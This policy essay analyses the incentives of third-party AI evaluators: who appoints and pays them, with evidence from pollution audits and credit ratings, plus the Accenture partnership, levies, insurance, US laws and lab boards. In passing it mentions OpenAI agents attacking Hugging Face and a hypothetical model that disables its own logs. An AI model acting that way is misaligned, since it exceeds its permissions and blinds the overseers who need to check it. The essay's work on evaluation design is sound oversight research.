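The best experimental evidence comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in western India that requires its more polluting plants to commission yearly environmental audits. The plants chose and paid their auditors. The state already had some safeguards, including limits on how many plants one auditor could take and how many years in a row an auditor could work at the same plant.

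These safeguards did not produce honest reports. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) found that auditors under the existing system reported 7% of plants as violating the limit for particulate matter (soot and dust), while independent measurements put the share at 59%. Many of the auditors' readings clustered just under the legal limit. Careless but honest auditors would have erred on both sides of the limit, so the clustering suggests that auditors chose numbers that would pass.

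The researchers ran a two-year trial with the state's pollution regulator. It covered 473 plants, of which they randomly placed 233 in a reformed system and left the rest under the old one. In the reformed system:

- The trial assigned auditors to plants at random, so plants could no longer choose them.
- Auditors received a fixed fee from a central pool instead of a negotiated fee from the plant.
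- Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random sample of the auditors' readings soon afterwards. The researchers called these repeat readings back-checks.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings agreed with the back-checks.

Auditors in the reformed system were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant complied with a pollution limit. The plants also cut their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations on average, with most of the reduction coming from the dirtiest plants. Few studies of auditing have found both more honest reporting and better behaviour by those audited.

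Some auditors worked at both kinds of plant during the same period, and they reported more truthfully in the reformed system, where their incentives were different. Differences in character or skill between auditors therefore can't explain the whole result.

But the reform changed how auditors were assigned, paid and checked all at once, so the trial can't show how much each change contributed. In the condition for candour, random assignment brings r₀ and r₁ closer together, because the plant no longer decides which auditors come back. Back-checks raise q. Pay for accuracy raises L, because an auditor loses more by reporting a false reading. Any of these changes could have produced most of the effect, or the effect could have depended on the combination.

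Random assignment and back-checks may well work better together than separately. An auditor who is assigned to a plant and paid a fixed fee has no reason to make the plant look good, but also has little reason to visit it, since inventing the readings at home is cheaper. Back-checks give the auditor a reason to take real readings. But if plants could still choose their auditors, an auditor who reported honestly for fear of back-checks might find no plant willing to hire them. A government that adopted only one of the two measures might therefore get much less than half of the benefit.

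Pay for accuracy began only in the second year, so comparing the two years could give an estimate of its effect. That estimate would be weaker evidence than the main result because other things also changed, including auditors' experience with back-checks. To separate the effects of random assignment and back-checks, researchers would need more groups: one with random assignment only, one with back-checks only, one with both and one with neither.

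The trial is therefore evidence that an audit system in which clients pay their auditors can become nearly useless, and that changing the incentives can fix much of the problem. It doesn't support the claim that paying AI evaluators from a common pool would be enough.

Some evaluations of an AI model are also harder to check than measurements of a chimney's emissions. An engineer can measure the emissions again within days, using the same kind of instrument, and compare the two numbers. A second AI evaluator could likewise rerun a fifth of the first evaluator's hacking tests on the same version of a model. It would have more trouble checking a judgement, such as whether a developer's argument for the safety of its model is convincing, because two honest experts might disagree.

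Another difference is that Gujarat's regulator could fine plants or order them to close, so the owner of a dirty plant had reason to clean it up once auditors started telling the truth. Few AI developers face similar penalties, so the same reform in AI might produce more honest reports without making any model safer.

### Emissions tests and credit ratings

Competition usually pushes businesses to give customers what they want, which for an auditor's customer may be a lenient audit. Bennett, Pierce, Snyder and Toffel (2013) tested this in *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, using 28 million vehicle emissions tests from more than 11,000 testing facilities in New York State. Drivers could choose where to take their cars, and the state limited what a facility could charge, so facilities had little room to compete on price.

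Facilities with more competitors nearby passed cars at higher rates. They were also more likely to lose a customer whose car they failed. The study is observational, and areas with many garages may differ from others in ways the researchers couldn't fully measure, but the pattern of lost customers supports their explanation.

An earlier study, *How Do Consumers Motivate Experts?* (Hubbard 2002), comes close to measuring the gap between r₀ and r₁ directly. It found that California drivers were about 30% more likely to choose an emissions-testing firm that had previously passed their car than one that had failed it. Drivers also paid attention to firms' overall failure rates, so a strict firm could lose business from people whose cars it had never tested.

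Drivers are an extreme case, because hardly any of them care whether other people trust the result. An AI developer might care a lot, because it wants customers, investors and governments to believe that its models are safe, and a report from an evaluator known for leniency may not persuade them. Credit ratings are a better comparison in this respect. A company that issues bonds wants a high rating, but it also needs investors to take it seriously.

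Bond rating agencies once charged investors for ratings, but later began charging the companies that issued the bonds. Moody's switched first, and Standard & Poor's (S&P) followed in 1974. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compares the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds before and after S&P switched. S&P's ratings were lower than Moody's when only Moody's charged issuers. After S&P began charging them too, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared. The increase occurred among bonds that were expected to bring larger fees or had lower credit quality, where S&P had the most to gain from rating generously.

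This evidence comes closer than the Gujarat trial to isolating the effect of who pays, since S&P remained the same company with much the same methods. The timing of S&P's change wasn't random, so something else may have altered its ratings at about the same time, although the comparison with Moody's rules out anything that affected both agencies equally. The evidence doesn't show that the higher ratings were wrong, since S&P might have been too strict before 1974.

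Becker and Milbourn (2011) found in *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* that as a third rating agency, Fitch, gained market share, Moody's and S&P issued higher ratings that predicted defaults less well. More AI evaluators would add skill and capacity, but this finding suggests that they could also make it easier for developers to shop for a favorable evaluator if developers keep the choice.

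Large repeat clients seem to get better treatment. Efing and Hau (2015), in *Structured Debt Ratings*, analysed about 6,500 ratings of bundled loans and similar products and found that agencies gave better ratings to issuers that brought them more business. This is what one would expect if an agency stands to lose more by being candid with a more valuable client.

The evidence is mixed. In *Testing Conflicts of Interest at Bond Rating Agencies with Market Anticipation*, Covitz and Harrison (2003) examined about 2,000 rating changes by Moody's and S&P. If the agencies were protecting issuers, they would be expected to delay downgrades until the bond market had reacted to the bad news. Covitz and Harrison found little sign of this and concluded that the agencies cared mainly about their reputations.

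Both findings could be correct. Ordinary corporate bonds come from thousands of companies, and each company matters little to a rating agency that investors have watched for decades. A few large banks supplied much of the bundled debt, which investors found hard to judge. *The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2012) presents a compatible theoretical model in which agencies inflate ratings more when many investors take them at face value and when reputation is worth less to the agency than current fees. The market for AI evaluation looks more like the one for bundled debt, with a handful of big clients and a complicated product that most readers of a report can't assess for themselves.

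### Accenture and the evaluators' conditions

On 18 September 2026, Anthropic announced that Accenture would provide its embedded evaluators. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Accenture will test models and their safeguards and assess whether the models behave as intended, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building evaluation capacity. Anthropic pays Accenture directly, but it told The Straits Times that in the long term "funding should come from pooled or government sources" (*Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*).

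Accenture was already Anthropic's business partner. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Accenture and Anthropic have run a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025. Accenture could therefore lose both its evaluation work and its share of the joint business if it reported an adverse finding, which makes V larger. If its future business with Anthropic were worth a hypothetical $100 million and the other numbers stayed as in the first example, candour would be in Accenture's financial interest only if L reached $500 million.

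Accenture also has more to lose than a small evaluator. It advises businesses and governments in many industries, and some of them might leave if they learned it had hidden a dangerous flaw. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* reports that Anthropic will bring in other evaluators and that Accenture will work for other developers. A second evaluator might find what Accenture left out, which raises q, and income from other developers would make Accenture less dependent on Anthropic. The commercial partnership is a serious conflict of interest, but it doesn't necessarily make Accenture less candid than a ten-person firm with one large client.

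On the day of the announcement, more than 100 researchers and heads of organizations, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, published an open letter that took a stricter view of independence. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) asks that developers not own or govern the organizations that embed with them. These organizations also "should not have other significant commercial business with" the developers or accept any reward that depends on the evaluation's findings.

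The letter doesn't rule out developers paying evaluators. Accenture's fee could meet the letter's terms if the fee doesn't depend on the findings, but the joint business group is hard to reconcile with those terms. The letter doesn't define "significant", so Accenture might argue that the group is a small part of a very large company. That argument would be weak if the group matters a great deal to the people who run the evaluation or to their superiors.

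Several of the letter's other conditions address the incentives behind the formula. One is that funding arrangements assure evaluators of continued money after an unflattering report, which would bring r₁ closer to r₀. Another is that developers embed several organizations and let them disclose where their conclusions differ, which would make it harder for a developer to publicize only the most favourable assessment.

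The letter cites the forum's own AEF-1 conditions as an example of terms that developers and evaluators could standardize. AEF-1 requires that the developer have no organizational or financial control over the evaluator and that the evaluator disclose potential conflicts of interest. It includes a checklist of questions, such as whether anyone working on the evaluation also works for the developer or a direct competitor.

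In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) argues that these conditions have large gaps. The employment question covers only current jobs, so it misses a recent job at the developer, past consulting and a pending offer. The scientific journal PNAS, by contrast, asks authors about the previous 48 months. In a METR assessment of Anthropic, one evaluator was discussing a job with Anthropic, yet the answer on the checklist was "No". Bak-Coleman cites the disclosures section of METR's own report for this, so METR seems to have disclosed more than the question required, while a less scrupulous evaluator could have answered "No" without mentioning the discussions.

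He also notes that the ban on financial control covers the developer under evaluation but not its competitors. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and Goodfire is now assessing OpenAI. If Anthropic still owns the stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but would not bar the assessment. The bias would differ from the usual one because a competitor might prefer a harsh report. Two American heart associations handle similar conflicts by letting experts with ties to a competing manufacturer discuss the affected recommendations but not vote on them.

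AEF-1's general duty to disclose relevant conflicts could cover some cases its specific questions miss. But evaluators would have to decide which conflicts are relevant, and people tend to judge their own conflicts leniently. Disclosure also leaves the incentive in place. A reader who learns that an evaluator may soon join the developer can trust the report less, but still doesn't know what a disinterested evaluator would have written.

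METR avoids part of the problem by refusing money from AI companies and, it says, from their executives. The Straits Times reports that METR was discussing embedded work at Anthropic, which METR would fund itself. Refusing payment removes fees from V, but V doesn't fall to zero, because future access to models still has value to METR and a future job with a developer still has value to its staff. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, has questioned METR's independence over its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff.

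A developer can influence an evaluator's text even without paying the evaluator. Under an unpaid agreement, METR assessed whether Claude Opus 5.5 could speed up AI research. Tom's Guide notes that Anthropic could review and edit the summary, although METR approved the final wording. Developers can also influence who does the evaluation. Mother Jones reports that in many cases OpenAI gets to approve each member of its outside assessors' teams. A developer with that power could keep out a particularly tough researcher without rejecting the whole organization.

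### The case for letting developers choose and pay

Speed is the most immediate argument for client-pays. Anthropic gave the "importance and urgency" of the work as its reason for paying Accenture directly, and a developer can sign a contract long before a legislature can create a public fund. This is a good reason to start with client-pays when the alternative is no outside evaluation. The reason weakens each year the arrangement continues, while evaluators and developers may both get used to the arrangement.

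Developers can also pay for much more evaluation than anyone else has offered to. In CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), the computer scientist Suresh Venkatasubramanian says evaluators need "a viable business model". Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* describes charitable funding as unpredictable and too small to support the sector. Anthropic's planned $1 billion over five years averages $200 million a year, 20 times the yearly budget of CAISI, the US government's evaluator. But paying for more evaluations improves safety only if the evaluations are honest. Gujarat had plenty of auditors before the trial, and the regulator could learn almost nothing from their reports about which plants were breaking the rules.

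The capacity argument is much stronger when the developer wants to hear bad news. Companies pay outside security experts to break into their computer systems, and an expert who finds no way in may not get another contract. r₁ can then be higher than r₀, and the client-pays arrangement rewards candour. The developer's motives change when the report is meant to reassure someone else, such as a regulator or a customer. The same evaluator might give a developer's engineers a frank list of flaws and later give the public a much gentler summary.

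The Frontier Model Forum, which represents the developers, says that developers may choose when to bring in assessors and how deep the assessment goes, according to what is most likely to produce useful results. Developers know their own schedules and systems better than outsiders do, so this discretion is sensible for planning internal testing. But a developer that suspects a problem could use it to schedule the assessment for after the release or to limit its depth.

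Another argument for having developers pay is fairness, since the company that creates a risk should bear the cost of checking it rather than be subsidized by taxpayers or charities. But this doesn't require the developer to choose the evaluator. A government could charge developers a levy and let someone else appoint the evaluator. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* proposes keeping the cost with developers by requiring them to buy liability insurance, so that insurers would risk their own money on the assessment.

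Legislators often let developers both choose and pay their auditors. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports that, from January 2028, Illinois will require developers with annual revenue above $500 million to commission independent audits and publish summaries. A developer covered by the law will no longer be able to give up audits after a bad report, but it can still look for a more lenient auditor, and a larger audit market may give it more to choose from.

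Defenders of the client-pays model can also argue that reputation gives both sides a reason to keep the evaluator honest, since an evaluator known for hiding problems would be of little use to a developer that wants the public's trust. The studies of corporate bonds and distressed companies suggest that this can work. But it depends on outsiders eventually discovering which evaluators were wrong, which may take years in AI because a dangerous tendency can go unnoticed until it causes harm.

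Outsiders can learn something sooner by watching what developers do after an adverse report, because rehiring shows up in public announcements. In August 2026 METR helped publish an unflattering account of how OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. In November OpenAI named METR as one of its four assessors, so r₁ was evidently not zero. However, METR's case is weak evidence about evaluators that depend on fees, and OpenAI was under heavy public pressure to pick credible assessors. Mother Jones reports that OpenAI described the new assessment as "less expansive" than the one METR had proposed.

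## Who else could appoint and pay the evaluator?

An evaluator's incentives depend on who chooses it as well as who pays it. In the condition for candour, an honest adverse report costs the evaluator (r₀ − r₁)V, where r₀ and r₁ are its chances of getting more work after a clean report and after an adverse one. Suppose a government taxes developers to fund evaluations but lets each developer pick its evaluator. With the numbers in the earlier example, an adverse report still costs the evaluator $1 million in expected work, so a reform that changes only the source of the money could achieve very little. If the developer pays but a regulator picks the evaluator without regard to past findings, r₀ and r₁ are equal and an adverse report costs the evaluator no expected work.

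### A compulsory levy

Kalkar and colleagues propose a levy that would change how evaluators are appointed and paid. Developers would pay a compulsory fee into a fund, on a sliding scale that accounts for how much work their models are likely to need. A fund administrator would collect the money, choose an IVO for each job and pay it. An oversight body would decide which organizations qualify as IVOs and review their work. The administrator would operate under the oversight body but have its own governance, with no role for developers or IVOs.

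IVOs would bid for each job by submitting a plan that set out the question, the methods and the evidence they needed. A committee whose members serve fixed terms and disclose their conflicts of interest would oversee the choice, comparing costs only among technically adequate plans. The developer could object to an IVO that had a documented conflict or lacked the right qualifications, but it couldn't pick the one most likely to be lenient. The administrator would pay the IVO as it reached agreed milestones, without needing to see the findings.

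The fund would also keep a protected reserve to pay for repeating evaluations, retesting models and responding to incidents. Neither the developers nor the original evaluators could veto this work. The reserve could do much the same job as the back-checks in Gujarat, because an IVO that hid a problem would risk another IVO finding it.

Kalkar and colleagues modelled the levy partly on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which Congress created after Enron's collapse to oversee the auditors of listed companies. The Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator, oversees the board. The PCAOB charges listed companies and broker-dealers an "accounting support fee", and a company that doesn't pay faces legal action. This is a good precedent for collecting the money but not for assigning the work, because the fee pays for the PCAOB itself, and listed companies still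 hire and pay their own auditors.

Drug regulation, another of their models, is a closer match in one respect. Since 1992 pharmaceutical companies have paid fees that help fund the US Food and Drug Administration's review of their drugs, but a company that dislikes the agency's reviewers can't go to a competing agency. However, the reviewers are public employees, whereas IVOs would be private bodies competing for contracts. The best evidence for paying private auditors from a pool and assigning them centrally is still the Gujarat trial, which introduced back-checks at the same time.

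The levy would create a new dependence, because the fund administrator could become an IVO's most important customer. An IVO that offended one developer under client-pays could look for work with another, but one that offended the administrator might lose most of its income. The administrator might, for instance, come under political pressure to avoid IVOs whose reports delay popular products. Random assignment would prevent this favouritism, but it could send a biology specialist to test a model's hacking skills. Kalkar and colleagues suggest rotation or competition among the IVOs qualified for a job, which keeps some of the benefit of random assignment.

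Under this payment rule, IVOs would receive nothing extra for finding more failures, so they would have one less reason to raise false alarms but also one less reason to keep looking. An IVO that noticed something odd outside its plan would have to justify changing the plan, and the oversight body would review any effect on the scope or budget. If the developer planned to release the model in ten days, a week of review would use up most of the remaining time. Giving each IVO a small budget for unplanned tests would reduce this problem.

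The proposal could benefit some of its authors. Two of the four organize FRAME, an initiative that provides shared testing infrastructure, and the fund would give grants for shared methods. The proposal would also have IVOs examine a much wider range of AI products, not only the most advanced models, which would enlarge the market for evaluators. It does recommend keeping decisions about grants separate from decisions about who is designated an IVO, and it acknowledges that many of the institutions it describes don't exist yet.

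AI developers could agree to pool money for evaluations without waiting for a law to impose a levy. Clothing brands that sign the International Accord, an agreement on the safety of textile and garment workers, pay fees on a sliding scale into a shared programme. Under a similar agreement among AI developers, however, a developer that disliked the findings could leave and stop paying. The AI industry has only a few large developers, so a single departure could remove a big share of the budget.

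### A review ordered by a regulator

A regulator can also make a company pay for a review that the company didn't ask for. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) can require a financial firm to undergo a review by an independent expert, called a "skilled person". According to Kalkar and colleagues, either the FCA or the firm appoints the expert, and the firm pays either way.

Under this arrangement, the company can't choose whether or when it is reviewed, which is especially useful after an incident. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI decided whether to invite outside investigators and on what terms. A regulator with the FCA's power could have ordered an investigation without paying for it.

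The effect on candour depends on who appoints the expert. If the regulator does, the company has little power to reward a mild report. If the company does, the expert may still hope to work for it again, although hiding anything should be riskier when a regulator has ordered the review.

The main weakness of ordered reviews is that the regulator has to suspect a problem first. Financial regulators receive a steady supply of information from the firms they supervise, but a government that learns about AI models mostly from developers' announcements could miss the cases that most need investigation. Ordered reviews therefore work better alongside routine evaluation than in place of it. Kalkar and colleagues use them this way, with panels of IVOs conducting extra assessments paid for from the protected reserve. They also point out that a law would have to define what justifies a review, or a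 regulator could use expensive reviews to punish companies it disliked.

### Donations

Donors can pay an evaluator that takes no money from developers, as they do at METR. Developers then have no fee to withdraw, and the evaluator decides what to work on, although it still needs a developer's permission to examine anything confidential. Donations can also pay for work that no customer would buy, such as developing a test for a danger that hasn't appeared yet.

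But donors have interests too. Fortune (2026) reports that the funders of AVERI, a standards institute, include Fathom, which campaigns for IVO laws, and the AI Underwriting Company, an insurer. Some current and former employees of leading AI companies have also contributed, though no executives have. Brundage, AVERI's founder, says these employees want more accountability. He has also said that insurers could push AI companies to hire auditors. If they did, an AI insurer would have a business interest in AVERI's standards. None of this shows that AVERI's work is biased, and having several funders makes it less dependent on any one of them.

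A donor's influence could push findings in the opposite direction from a developer's. A donor who gives because they think AI is very dangerous may lose interest in an evaluator that repeatedly finds no danger. An evaluator that expects this has a reason to emphasize alarming results. This incentive is probably weaker than the one a paying client creates, since many donors want accurate answers, but it has the same form as the condition for candour, with the donor in the developer's place.

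### Government evaluators

When a government evaluates AI models itself, taxpayers usually provide the money and officials decide what to examine. Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Public vs Private Bodies*, studied when governments do this in other industries. They compared nine auditing regimes, mostly American:

- approval of civil aircraft, radio devices and medical software
- cybersecurity at nuclear plants, government contractors and power grids
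- audits of listed companies' annual reports and risk monitoring of financial securities
- audits of large online platforms in the European Union

They divided each regime into developing the audit, collecting the evidence and judging it, and asked how involved public bodies were in each step. In aviation, public bodies play a large part in all three. For radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence while public bodies oversee the auditors.

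Public bodies tended to be more involved when an industry could seriously harm outsiders, its risks were uncertain, compliance was costly to check, the evidence was sensitive, or it had only a few large companies. Advanced AI has most of these characteristics. Stein and colleagues therefore recommend that public bodies take a direct part in safety-critical evaluations, especially those that require access to a model's internal workings. They think private firms under public oversight may be more efficient at auditing a developer's management and security, and at running tests that need only a model's answers.

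The recommendation rests on a trade-off between independence and efficiency. Stein and colleagues argue that the auditors with the fewest conflicts of interest, including public bodies and academics, may be slower and less flexible than private firms. They would prioritize independence where a mistake could endanger the public, and give more weight to speed and cost where the stakes are lower.

An evaluator's speed affects its results as well as its costs. Kalkar and colleagues estimate that a leading developer releases a new model about every two months on average. Suppose a private evaluator needs three weeks to examine a model and a public body needs ten. The public body's report might be more candid, but it would arrive after the developer had released its next model, so the developer could dismiss the findings as out of date. Starting the evaluation before release would help, if the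 developer allowed it.

The comparison of nine regimes is better evidence of what governments usually do than of what they should do with AI. It doesn't show that this trade-off is unavoidable, or that public auditing works better in dangerous industries. Stein and colleagues say clearly that they studied who does the auditing, not how well they do it. They assume that a regime is likely to work if its auditors' characteristics suit its industry, but governments can choose badly. One of the nine regimes monitors the risks of financial securities, a field in which credit ratings failed disastrously before the 2008 financial crisis.

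Like METR, government institutes depend on developers for access, because they examine unreleased models mostly under voluntary agreements. If an institute publishes a harsh report, the developer can give it less time with the next model or stop cooperating. Stein and colleagues want governments to guarantee access by law, which would remove this pressure.

An institute with a small budget also depends on others, because it has to leave most of the work to them, even if it is otherwise independent. CAISI's $10 million a year would pay for only about 20 people at the top salary METR has advertised, with nothing left for computers or offices. Stein and colleagues roughly estimate that a jurisdiction as large as the United States or the European Union could need hundreds of public employees to audit AI.

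Charging developers fees would help only if the institute could keep the money. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) shows, for example, that the fees AI auditors pay to California's new registry will go into a special fund, which the agency running the registry can spend only with the state legislature's approval. Stein and colleagues recommend a mix of public money and industry fees. The US Environmental Protection Agency and the motor industry have jointly funded the Health Effects Institute in this way. The institute studies air pollution and has separate committees to evaluate projects independently of both sponsors.

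An evaluator's dependence on political favour may be the hardest to remove. Ministers or presidents can replace an institute's director, change its priorities or tell it not to publish. A government that wants its AI industry to grow may be reluctant to hear bad news about a leading developer, while one in a dispute with a developer may be too ready to accept it. CAISI is exposed to both kinds of pressure because it lacks a permanent leader and the White House has requested informal reports, though this doesn't show that politics has altered any particular finding. A fixed term for the director and a legal duty to publish would give a public evaluator some protection. Kalkar and colleagues suggest that the body designating IVOs could sit outside government, partly to protect it from political shifts and avoid caps on public salaries.

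### Compulsory insurance

AI Frontiers proposes compulsory insurance, under which a developer's insurer, rather than the developer, would choose the evaluator. The insurer would assess the developer's models, or hire someone to do it, before setting the premium the developer pays. If a model then caused harm that the policy covered, the insurer would pay.

An insurer that missed a serious danger would lose money, so it would have a strong reason to hire a competent evaluator and listen to bad news. After an adverse finding, it could also charge the developer a higher premium until the developer fixed the problem. LawAI, a legal research institute that republished the proposal, adds that an insurer covering many companies gains more from shared safety research than any one of them does, so it may be more willing to fund that research.

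An insurer has a financial reason to prevent only the losses it would have to cover. Suppose an insurer would pay at most $1 billion for a disaster that would cost society $100 billion, and a thorough evaluation would cut the chance of the disaster from 1% to 0.5%. The evaluation would save the insurer an average of $5 million and society an average of $500 million. If it cost $20 million, the insurer wouldn't buy it, although society would gain 25 times the price. Raising the limit on the insurer's payout would help, but no private insurer could cover the largest disasters people fear from AI.

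Insurers may also know too little to judge the risk. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* explains that insurers can't see which models their customers use or whether the safeguards customers describe exist. It adds that cyber insurance took roughly 20 years to mature, and that its insurers still never built a system for verifying customers' security. Compulsory insurance could repeat this pattern, with insurers setting high prices and low coverage limits instead of examining models closely.

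The benefit also depends on competition among insurers. A developer could look for the insurer with the least demanding evaluator, although a lenient insurer would lose money from its mistakes, which a lenient auditor usually doesn't. A very large developer might prefer to create its own insurer, which would let it choose its evaluator again. Insurers would also have little reason to publish what they learned, since they benefit from knowing a customer's risks better than their competitors do.

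Insurers would gain business from a legal requirement to buy insurance, so their support for it deserves some caution. They also profit when more companies adopt AI, because each adopter is a potential customer. Transformer's *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure* presents this as an advantage because insurers want both wide adoption and accurate estimates of risk. The two aims could conflict if an accurate estimate would deter companies from adopting a product.

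### What American legislators have chosen

American legislators have mostly left the choice and the bill with developers. The table covers the main laws and the leading federal bill.

| Law or bill | Who is covered? | Who selects the evaluator? | Who pays? | Is review compulsory? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813, signed September 2026 | Auditors that want the state to designate them as IVOs | Left open, so normally the developer | The assessed company may pay market rates | No |
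| California AB 1405, signed September 2026 | Auditors that check compliance with state law | Left open, so normally the audited company | The audited company may pay; auditors pay for the registry | No, but auditors must register from 2029 |
| Illinois SB 315, signed July 2026 | Developers with annual revenue above $500 million | The developer | The developer | Yes, every year from 2028 |
| Connecticut pilot, enacted May 2026 | Companies that volunteer their AI systems | The state approves up to five IVOs; companies would typically choose among them | Typically the company | No |
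| Federal FRONTIER bill, introduced July 2026 | The largest developers | The developer, from a list of licensed IVOs | Typically the developer | Yes, every six months if it passes |

SB 813, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September, gives an existing department, the Government Operations Agency, until January 2028 to write the criteria for designating IVOs. Earlier versions of the bill had two provisions that are not in the law. One version, which AI Frontiers reported had failed, would have protected developers from some lawsuits if they met an accredited private body's standards. California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) records that a version from January 2026 would have created a state commission on AI safety.

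The signed text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), does not require developers to hire an IVO. An IVO may take payment from the company it assesses, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. California will write procedures for suspending IVOs or ending their designation, which must take account of conflicts of interest and false statements in audit reports. The threat of losing its designation raises L in the condition for candour, because an IVO caught hiding a problem would lose more than one client. But the law does little to make discovery more likely. IVOs must report each year on their methods and funding, but not on their findings.

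AB 1405 regulates auditors but doesn't require anyone to commission an audit. From 2029, only registered auditors may sell or conduct audits of whether a company has the controls it needs to comply with state law. An auditor can't review its own work or assign anyone who held a relevant job at the audited company in the previous 12 months. An earlier version would also have barred auditors from joining the company for 12 months after the audit. The final law only forbids individuals from seeking or negotiating a job there while they are working on the audit, so an auditor who wants one can wait until the report is finished to pursue it.

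The state estimated that running an earlier version of the registry would cost $5 million to $10 million a year, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025). The higher figure equals CAISI's whole budget. AB 1405 allows accountants to follow their own profession's standards instead of its independence rules, which may make it easier for accounting firms to enter the market.

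Illinois is the only state that requires outside audits of AI developers. According to DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026), the auditor will check whether a developer complies with the part of the law on safety frameworks, the documents in which developers describe how they manage catastrophic risks. Developers write their own frameworks, so a developer could pass the audit by following a weak one. The auditor must be financially independent of the leading developers, which presumably rules out financial ties other than the audit fee.

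The Illinois law gives the auditor access to all necessary materials, so a developer can't legally respond to a tough auditor by withholding evidence. But the developer redacts the report before sending it to state officials or publishing it. It may remove material to protect trade secrets, security or public safety, and must describe what it removed and why as far as those concerns allow. No state body has an explicit right to the full report. Because the law already requires developers to grant access, the state doesn't need to let them control redactions to persuade them to do so. Giving the full report to the Attorney General in confidence would let an official check whether the redactions were justified.

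The penalties in Illinois are small for companies of this size. Latham & Watkins (2026) report a maximum of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. These amounts are less than 0.2% and 0.6% of a covered developer's annual revenue, respectively. Bad publicity may matter more to these companies than the fine.

Connecticut's pilot instead rewards companies by letting them use an IVO's verification of their AI system as supporting evidence if someone sues them, though it doesn't protect them completely. California courts may also treat an audit under a recognized standard as relevant evidence. Such rewards could attract companies that would otherwise avoid outside review, but they also give companies a reason to want a certificate more than a frank list of faults. In the earlier example, the lowest estimate from three honest evaluators averaged about 7.5%. If a company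 could commission all five Connecticut IVOs and publish only the lowest estimate, that average would fall to about 6.5%.

Other states have gone less far. Virginia has commissioned a study of IVOs, and an Ohio bill would create a voluntary licence that the state could revoke if an IVO lost its independence.

The federal FRONTIER bill would require reviews and have IVOs report to federal overseers, but Congress had not passed it by October 2026. An earlier discussion draft would have protected IVOs from lawsuits except for wilful misconduct. That protection could encourage cautious firms to enter a risky business, and an IVO that deliberately hid a finding might still be sued. But an IVO that avoided looking for problems would face much less legal risk, because a plaintiff would have to prove intent, which is usually harder to prove than carelessness.

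Some of the strongest supporters of these laws have a stake in them. Fathom was the official source of SB 813, and one of its staff claims in the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* that Fathom colleagues developed the IVO model. Werner (2025) announced in *BABL AI Supports California's Groundbreaking AI Auditor Enrollment Bill* that BABL AI, which sells AI audits, supported an early version of AB 1405. A registry could bring BABL AI more customers by making auditors look more trustworthy and shutting out unregistered competitors.

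Developers have made their own federal proposals. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* criticizes OpenAI's proposal for letting each developer hire its own auditor, and prefers government-licensed evaluators. Anthropic's proposal would have CAISI set the safety outcomes that developers must meet. But according to Kalkar and colleagues, a draft bill that Anthropic offered to Congress would let the government act only if an evaluation found an imminent catastrophic risk, such as a cyberattack that could kill at least 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage. If an independent evaluator showed that a model regularly disables its own logs, the bill would not let the government delay the model's release unless the evaluator also showed that a catastrophe was imminent.

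## What incentives does a board that answers to the lab face?

Some developers have set up boards that can stop them from releasing a model, a power few governments have. Members of these and other lab-facing boards, which report to the developer first, may follow successive models for years, while an outside evaluator often stays only a few weeks. Board members therefore have more chances to notice a problem, but also more to lose by falling out with the company's leaders.

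### A supervisor who can keep quiet

In 1986 the economist Jean Tirole published a model of this difficulty with a principal, a supervisor and an agent. The principal can't directly observe the agent's work and relies on the supervisor to report on it. Sometimes the supervisor finds proof of something that would cost the agent money if the principal knew. The supervisor can't forge such proof but can hide it, and the agent may reward the supervisor for doing so. Both can gain from hiding the proof whenever reporting it would cost the agent more than it would earn the supervisor.

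The principal has two main remedies. It can offer a larger reward for a damaging report than the agent can offer for hiding it, or it can change the agent's terms so that the agent loses less from such a report.

When a board answers to the lab, the public is the principal, the board is the supervisor and the lab's managers are the agent. The public is in a much weaker position than the principal in Tirole's model, because it didn't hire the board and can't easily reward it. The lab usually writes the board's charter, chooses its first members and pays its costs, so the agent has designed the supervisor's contract. The public also can't punish silence, because it can't tell whether the board found nothing or hid something.

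The same three roles exist inside the company. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2024) describes directors as principals who are legally responsible for overseeing risk but mostly work part-time and rely on what executives tell them. Executives may tell them what they want to hear, so a safety committee can fail even if all its members are honest, because they may never learn about the problem.

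Money is often a minor part of what board members stand to lose. Schuett, Reuel and Carlier report in *How to design an AI ethics board* that Axon, which makes Taser weapons, paid each member of its former ethics board $5,000 a year plus $5,000 per meeting. With two official meetings a year, that came to $15,000, and the fear of losing it is unlikely to keep people with other careers quiet. Members of Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews decisions about posts on Facebook and Instagram, reportedly earn six-figure salaries, so they have more money to lose.

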